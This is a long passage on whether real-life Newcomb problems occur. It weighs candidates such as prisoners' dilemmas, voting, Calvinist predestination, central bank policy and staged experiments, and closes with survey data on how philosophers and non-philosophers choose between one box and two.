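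With Lewis's payoffs, that tendency would only have to be slight. Someone has probably faced a one-off dilemma with very unequal stakes while thinking that the other person was likely to reason as she did. But this is a guess about what people believe, and the existence of prisoners' dilemmas doesn't establish it.

### Bermúdez against Lewis

In 2013, Bermúdez claimed that a prisoners' dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players know they are similar enough for each to simulate the other. He argues that a player who knows this can't take seriously the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. But a prisoners' dilemma needs all four outcomes, so Bermúdez concludes that such a player is no longer in one.

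Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replied that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The title quotes the passage where Lewis explains that replicas vary in quality, and that passage is the main difficulty for Bermúdez. If a player thinks there is a 51% chance that the other will match her, the two mixed outcomes still have a combined chance of 49%. She has good reason to take them seriously, yet with Lewis's payoffs the theories already disagree at that probability.

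Walker objected that Bermúdez had just assumed the prisoners' dilemma to be harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez answered with a distinction from game theory. In a strategic choice, what is rational for one person depends on the choices of another person who is also choosing rationally. In a parametric choice, only the agent chooses, and everything else is fixed. Bermúdez counts prisoners' dilemmas as strategic and Newcomb's problem as parametric, because the predictor in effect knows what the player will do, makes no real choice, and has no preferences among the outcomes. On his view, assuming that the prisoners are alike turns a game between two independent choosers into a one-person decision.

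Walker denied that this distinction could support rejecting Lewis's view. In 2023, Badici defended Lewis in more detail. He argues that a modestly reliable predictor does not know what the player will do and could have predicted otherwise, and that a predictor can also be said to prefer correct predictions to mistaken ones. Badici adds that Lewis required only some process whose result could support a prediction, not that the prisoners be highly similar. He counts the other prisoner's choice as such a process, even if it supports only a weak prediction.

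Badici's answer to the 2013 argument is convincing. His answer to the later one is less so, because a predictor who wants to be right still isn't trying to win money from the player. But even if Bermúdez is right about game theory, he concludes only that the choice shouldn't be called a prisoners' dilemma. A one-person decision can still meet all five of his conditions for a Newcomb problem. He comes close to admitting this in a note on elections. There he says that voting can't be a prisoners' dilemma if voters see their votes as evidence about other people's, but allows that one might still think it a real-life Newcomb problem. To rule such cases out, he has to rely on his argument from self-knowledge, which is weakest when the players reason alike.

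Badici thinks Lewis's view makes Newcomb problems ubiquitous, but he grants that the theories don't conflict in many of them. He says the payoffs are easy to adjust until a conflict appears. That is true of examples in a paper, but people in real dilemmas can't change their payoffs.

### Voting

An election can be a prisoners' dilemma with millions of players. Each supporter of a candidate would rather stay at home, but they would all be worse off if everyone did. In Gallow's version, a voter who goes to the polls gains evidence that others like her are going too, and therefore that her candidate will win, though her own vote will almost certainly make no difference.

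According to Bermúdez, Ahmed sets three conditions for voting to be a Newcomb problem. Staying at home must dominate voting because voting is inconvenient. The voter must be practically certain that her vote won't decide the result. And she must take her vote as a sign of what others will do. Ahmed suggests that the last condition may explain why so many people vote. In support, he cites a study of students before a 1992 Canadian referendum, in which those planning to vote Yes expected a higher Yes vote than those planning to vote No.

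Bermúdez doubts the first and last conditions. People vote out of loyalty or obligation, or because voting stands for something they care about. If these motives outweigh the inconvenience, staying at home doesn't dominate, and both theories can recommend voting. He also notes that the Canadian students may have planned to vote Yes because they expected Yes to win and wanted to "surf the wave". In that case, they need not have treated their votes as evidence of anything.

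The study is also limited because it compares different people, while a Newcomb problem needs one person whose expectations would differ depending on what she did. It also concerns which way people vote, while the supposed conflict is about whether to vote at all. A candidate's supporter who votes may learn that other people with her sense of duty are voting too, but some of them support the other side. Her vote is good news for her candidate only if it is stronger evidence of turnout on her own side than on the other.

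If the stakes are high, even a weak signal could be enough for EDT to recommend voting. If a voter values victory 1,000 times as much as avoiding the trouble of voting, EDT recommends voting once doing so raises her probability of victory by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But if she cares about the effects on millions of people, even a tiny chance of casting the deciding vote may justify voting, and then CDT will also recommend it. The two theories conflict only if she cares enough for the evidence to matter but not enough for that tiny chance to matter. Some voters may well be like this, but no one has shown that they are typical.

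### Calvinists

Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, finds a Newcomb problem in *The Protestant Ethic*, the sociologist Max Weber's account of Calvinism and the habit of working hard and saving. Bertram's example is a Calvinist who sees virtue as a sign that God has chosen her for heaven. Partying dominates hard work because it is more fun whether she is going to heaven or hell, but she works anyway because she wants that sign. Readers of Bertram's post pointed out that Michael Resnik had used the Calvinist example in a 1987 textbook, and Schwarz asks in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* whether Resnik wasn't right to call this a real-life Newcomb problem.

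If Bertram is right about what Weber's Calvinists believed, many people have faced this choice. But his readers disagreed about the theology. One thought that a person chosen for heaven could still lose her place through bad behaviour, which would make good behaviour a cause of salvation. Others replied that on the Calvinist view God's choice doesn't depend on how people behave. Another said that a believer can notice the signs of election in herself but can't choose to have them, any more than an ugly person can choose to be attractive.

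That last comment puts the correlation in doubt. If God's grace works by making people want to be good, a believer who longs to party already has evidence that she lacks grace, and working reluctantly doesn't cancel it. Her work is evidence of grace only if she thinks that grace also shows itself in resisting temptation. A believer could hold that view, and since heaven matters so much more to her than a party, even very weak evidence would make working the better choice under EDT.

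But a small doubt about predestination would remove the conflict, as a small doubt about Fisher's hypothesis does for the smoker. If a believer values salvation a million times as much as partying, a one-in-500,000 chance that hard work helps earn it is enough for CDT to recommend work too. So the conflict arises only for believers with exceptionally firm faith in predestination. There have presumably been some, which makes this a stronger candidate than its odd theology might suggest.

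### Central banks

In one candidate from economics, the public is the predictor. A central bank decides whether to expand the money supply, and businesses and workers set prices and wages based on what they expect the bank to do.

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Bank holds back | Second best: stable prices | Worst: recession |
| Bank expands | Best: employment rises | Third best: inflation and no extra jobs |

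For the bank, expanding dominates holding back. But if the public is good at anticipating what the bank will do, holding back is evidence that the public expects stable prices, so EDT can recommend holding back where CDT recommends expanding.

Bermúdez also applies his argument from self-knowledge here, and it works better than for the original boxes. The public can't scan the bankers' brains, so it has to rely on the bank's record, its speeches and the state of the economy, all of which the bank knows about. The bank can also look at surveys of expected inflation before it decides. Once it knows what the public expects, its decision gives it no further evidence about those expectations, so the fourth of Bermúdez's conditions fails.

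The third condition is also in doubt, because central banks make such decisions repeatedly. A surprise expansion this year will lead the public to expect more inflation next year. Because the bank's choice causes this, a bank following CDT can hold back to avoid it. The conflict is easier to find in a government that will soon leave office and doesn't care about its successor, but such a government would have little reason to care about being predictable either.

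### Three verdicts

Ahmed considers several realistic cases, including economic and psychological ones, but accepts only versions of the prisoners' dilemma as Newcomb problems. Elections can count as such versions if voters meet his three conditions. This conclusion also suits his defence of EDT because, as Schwarz notes, neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong in a prisoners' dilemma.

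Grafstein, a political scientist, takes a much broader view. His chapter in the 2018 collection is titled "Newcomb's Problem Is Everyone's Problem". In the University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, he says that the problem "isn't an esoteric issue" and bears on many political and social decisions, most notably voting. Social scientists find many cases of similar people behaving similarly, but these support Grafstein's conclusion only if the people themselves see their choices as evidence.

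Briggs, by contrast, argues in the abstract of a talk titled *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that cases in which decision rules conflict are rare, and that changing other parts of the problem's description can often deal with them. Several of the everyday candidates seem to support this. Adding a voter's sense of duty to her payoffs can make both theories recommend voting, and adding next year's inflation to the bank's payoffs can make both recommend restraint. This is harder to do for the dilemmas that Ahmed accepts, in which two people meet once, have a great deal to gain from each other's cooperation, and suspect that they think alike.

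## Staged choices and surveys of philosophers

The main doubt about the everyday candidates concerns what the people in them believe. Experimenters have more control over those beliefs, because they can set the payoffs, explain how the prediction works and question people afterwards. If they can stage a choice that meets Bermúdez's conditions, Newcomb problems can occur even if illness and elections never produce one.

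### Whether anyone could stage one

Ahmed discusses a version with a 90% accurate predictor, which he calls "science-fictional", and says that no real person has ever faced it or ever will. Neal (2026), a statistician, quotes this remark in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* and rejects it. Neal thinks a moderately accurate predictor could be built using only present technology and the statistical patterns in how people choose.

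In Neal's set-up, the predictor examines a participant in one room and fills the boxes. The participant then has ample time to think in another room. The delay matters because anything she thinks before the prediction could influence it, which would make her reasoning a cause of what is in the box. Slezak's proposed experiment relies on brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. Neal calls such a short gap "ridiculous".

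Neal also requires that, whichever choice the participant makes, nothing she knows about herself should change how likely she thinks the prediction is to match it. Suppose the predictor simply assumes that economists take both boxes and everyone else takes one. It might beat chance, but an economist who knows the method already knows that her opaque box is empty, so she learns nothing about the prediction from her choice. A useful predictor has to pick up on something that influences the participant's choice and that she can't detect in herself. Nozick wanted the same kind of hidden influence in his inherited disease example, and Bermúdez doubts that any real case provides it. He challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires. Neal offers his scenarios as an answer, though he doubts, for practical, ethical and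 financial reasons, that anyone will ever run them.

He is less hopeful about near-perfect prediction, which he thinks would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, she couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. A simulated participant's choice determines the prediction, so CDT would also recommend taking one box. On this argument, the theories conflict only when the predictor is mediocre.

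An experimenter also has to keep the participant from suspecting a trick. As before, let r be the smaller prize divided by the larger. The theories conflict only if her choice shifts the probability of the larger prize by more than r and she gives a probability below r to the hypothesis that her choice controls what is in the box. Making the prizes closer in size raises r, which allows the participant to be more suspicious but requires a better predictor.

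### A computer program as predictor

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) tried a version with a computer program as the predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a later paper on how ordinary people respond to the problem, describes the experiment. The program was fictitious, but it supposedly predicted each participant's choice from an existing database, which made it clearer that the choice could not affect the prediction. Of 40 participants, 14 (35%) took both boxes and 26 took one. Shafir and Tversky attributed the majority's choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the outcome without believing that they can.

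In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz says that these participants arguably faced a real Newcomb problem. The program was fictitious, but he thinks a person faces the problem as long as she believes that someone or something has predicted her choice. He reports that Ahmed disagrees.

We can't tell from the choices alone whether participants followed CDT or EDT. A participant who took both boxes may have followed CDT, or she may have thought the program was useless, in which case EDT would also have recommended both. One who took a single box may have seen her choice as evidence of the contents. But if she half believed that her choice could affect them, CDT may have recommended one box too. CDT and EDT conflicted only for participants who trusted the program and thought the contents were beyond their control.

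### The memory pill

Schwarz suggests a design he thinks may be better. A participant swallows a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows her a transparent box holding $10 and an opaque box, and says the contents will go to her favourite charity. He tells her she faced the same choice yesterday, with the same information and the same pill. If she took only the opaque box yesterday, it holds $1,000 today, and if she took both, it is empty. She has already watched him make the offer to other people, some of them on many successive days, and predict their choices correctly.

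The people she watched could be paid actors, and the pill need not work. Schwarz thinks that many people in her position would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. Because r is only 0.01, 80% confidence is enough for EDT to recommend one box, as long as she thinks there is at least a 51% chance that she would choose the same way on both days.

This is a good answer to the argument from self-knowledge. The predictor is the participant herself, working through the same problem a day earlier. She may know her own tastes perfectly and still not know what she will conclude until she has finished reasoning.

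But the design is flawed because she has seen people receive the offer day after day and may expect to receive it again tomorrow. Today's choice would then determine what is in tomorrow's box. If she thinks there is more than a 1% chance of another round, it is worth giving up $10 today for a chance at $1,000 tomorrow, so CDT also recommends taking only one box. Neal's conditions rule this out by requiring that participants have no reason to influence a later prediction. The experimenter would have to convince her that this was the last round.

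He would also have to convince her that he couldn't change the contents after she chose, since a 1% suspicion that he could would be enough to change CDT's advice. Putting $100 in the transparent box would raise both limits to 10%. She would then need to think she was about 56% likely to choose the same way twice, which still seems easy to believe.

### A real-money experiment

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version of Newcomb's problem with real money. Participants could take Box B alone or together with Box A, which held $1. They were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The system actually made no predictions. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 who believed that a random wheel had determined its contents.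 In the second study, with 601 participants, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI system and 15% with a random generator.

With these prizes, r is one third, so EDT recommends taking only Box B if the participant thinks the system is more than two-thirds accurate. In the second study, the average estimate was about 62%. At 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so both theories recommend taking both. Some participants presumably gave estimates above two thirds, and they may have faced a Newcomb problem. But the researchers asked only how often the system would match the choice a participant had actually made. To work out what EDT recommends to her, we would also need to know how likely she thought a match would have been if she had chosen differently.

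Participants who took one box gave similar estimates of the predictor's accuracy to those who took both, so it is not clear that they took one box because they trusted the predictor. A substantial minority also took one box when a random device had filled it, which neither theory recommends.

A larger prize would fix the problem with the payoffs. If Box B could hold $20, EDT would recommend taking it alone at any accuracy above 52.5%, and the average participant's estimate would be well over that. This makes it hard to agree with Ahmed that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem, at least if a participant's belief in the predictor is enough to make the problem real.

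Naito and Shirado also presented 303 people with imaginary everyday cases. In one, a job candidate has finished her interviews with a company that makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already made its decision, and she must choose whether to interview at another firm. Across three such stories, people chose the equivalent of one-boxing 27% of the time when an AI system made the prediction and 37% of the time when a human expert did, compared with 11% when there was no prediction. A real candidate could face this choice, but she would have to know the company's rule and be confident that it wouldn't withdraw the offer if it learned of the other interview.

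### Betting on the Past

Ahmed devised a case that requires a belief in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, but no predictor. In "Betting on the Past", Alice must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
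| Second bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

The first bet is $9 better whether P is true or false, and Alice can't change the past, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes the first bet, the past can't have caused her to take the second, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes the second bet and determinism is true, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends the second bet if she is confident enough in determinism. If d is her probability that the past determines her choice, the second bet is worth d × $1 − (1 − d) × $10, which is better than losing $1 when d is above 9/11, or about 82%.

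Ahmed thinks the second bet is intuitively right, which would support EDT. Weirich gives the causalist reply that if Alice takes the first bet and loses $1, she would have lost more by taking the second.

Unlike in the medical cases, self-knowledge can't remove the conflict here. Learning about her motives may help Alice predict which bet she will take, but it doesn't weaken the connection between that bet and P, because P is defined in terms of her choice. Since many people believe in determinism, anyone could find a suitable participant and offer her the bets. Paying out on the second bet would be harder, because someone would have to establish whether determinism is true.

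Alice's choice less clearly meets Bermúdez's first condition, that one act dominates the other. The first bet wins $10 only if P is true, but if P is true, Alice takes the second bet, so she can never win the $10. Without that outcome, dominance no longer favours the first bet. The same problem arises with a predictor who can't be wrong, but not with one who is right 60% of the time. Betting on the Past therefore avoids the objection from self-knowledge but faces this one.

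Ahmed has also looked for examples in quantum physics. In *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) consider an experiment in which measurements on two separated particles give correlated results. They argue that realistic conflicts between EDT and CDT arise under three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, but concede that none arises under the many-worlds interpretation.

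### What non-philosophers choose

Experiments with imaginary choices are cheaper than staged ones, but they raise similar doubts about what people believe. Most people chose one box in earlier polls. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 483 of 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1974 did so, as did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment. Its own two studies gave opposite results.

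In both, participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already predicted whether they will accept. If it predicted that they would refuse, $1 million is already in their bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and accepting it to two-boxing.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 343 | 320 |
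| Kept after exclusions | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxed | 84 (85%) | 31 (34%) |
| Two-boxed | 15 (15%) | 61 (66%) |

The second study added a sentence saying that the machine bases its predictions on information it collects about people before the show. This was meant to rule out backward causation, in which the choice affects the earlier prediction. The researchers added two comprehension questions that drew attention to cases in which the machine was wrong, because the original two covered only cases in which it was right. They also recruited participants through a different website.

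The researchers conclude that people are more likely to two-box the more successfully a study rules out backward causation. They suspect that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal, and that thinking about the machine's possible errors breaks this habit. They credit the questions more than the added sentence, since Shafir and Tversky had included similar information and most of their participants still one-boxed.

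This is plausible, but the researchers changed three things at once and did not measure beliefs about causation directly. They also excluded about 71% of the people in each study, mostly for failing attention checks or comprehension questions. People who correctly answer four questions about the payoffs may be unusually likely to notice that accepting the $1,000 always pays more.

If the researchers are right, many one-boxers in these experiments were responding to a different problem from the one intended. Someone who thinks refusing the $1,000 helps bring about the million has a causal reason to refuse it, so refusing is rational under both CDT and EDT.

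Many of the two-boxers may not have been responding to it either. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice and say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Someone who trusts the machine should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, because she would then almost certainly have a million. Yet in the second study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had accepted it. They may have misunderstood the question or wanted to seem consistent. But if they thought that accepting was the better news, then accepting was also the right choice according to EDT. Only five gave the answers a causal decision theorist would expect, accepting the money while hoping to learn that they had refused it.

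### What philosophers choose

Philosophers are more likely to understand the problem as intended. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked them "one box or two boxes?" in surveys in 2009 and 2020. According to its *Preliminary Survey results*, 21.3% of 931 respondents in 2009 accepted or leaned towards one box, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 47.4% gave other answers. In the 2020 *Survey Results*, 31.2% of 1,071 respondents favoured one box, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 30.8% gave other answers.

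The reported shares for both options are about eight to ten percentage points higher in 2020 than in 2009, mainly because PhilPapers counted the answers differently. The 2009 figures include people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough, as part of "other". The 2020 figures leave out 714 such people. In 2020, respondents could also endorse both options, and PhilPapers surveyed a much wider range of departments. For a fairer comparison, PhilPapers counts only people who endorsed a single option, and compares the 99 departments from 2009 with 100 similar ones from 2020. The table also includes the full 2020 survey, again counting only people who endorsed a single option.

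| | One box | Two boxes | Everyone else | One-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (931 people) | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% | 40% |
| 2020, comparable departments (648) | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% | 39% |
| 2020, all departments (1,785) | 18.4% | 23.1% | 58.5% | 44% |

Opinion hardly changed in comparable departments or among the philosophers who answered in both years. Among these repeat respondents, one-boxing went from 23.1% to 21.7% and two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%. Two-boxers have a clear but modest lead among philosophers who pick a side, so opinion is less evenly divided than it was among Nozick's friends and students.

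Most of the "everyone else" group in the full 2020 survey skipped the question or didn't know the issue. These 714 people were 40% of all respondents. Another 330, or 18.5%, gave some other answer. The options included being undecided, finding the question too unclear and thinking there was no fact of the matter. A philosopher who thinks the problem is incoherent might well have chosen one of the last two, but so might someone with a different complaint.

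Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post analysing what PhilPapers describes as its most recent survey, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Among the 22 in the comparable departments, the figures were 73% and 23%. The post also reports that two-boxing was more popular among these specialists than among 31 decision theorists in 2009, and one-boxing less popular. But in a group of 22, one person's answer moves the result by almost five percentage points, so the change could easily be due to chance.

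Neither survey included a question about whether Newcomb problems occur, and a philosopher's choice of boxes doesn't show what she thinks about that. Lewis took both boxes and thought Newcomb problems were common in the form of prisoners' dilemmas. Neal also takes both, but thinks his realistic scenarios will probably never happen. Ahmed defends one-boxing and accepts hardly any realistic cases. Schwarz, who criticises Ahmed's defence of EDT, thinks a pill and two boxes might be enough to create a realistic case.
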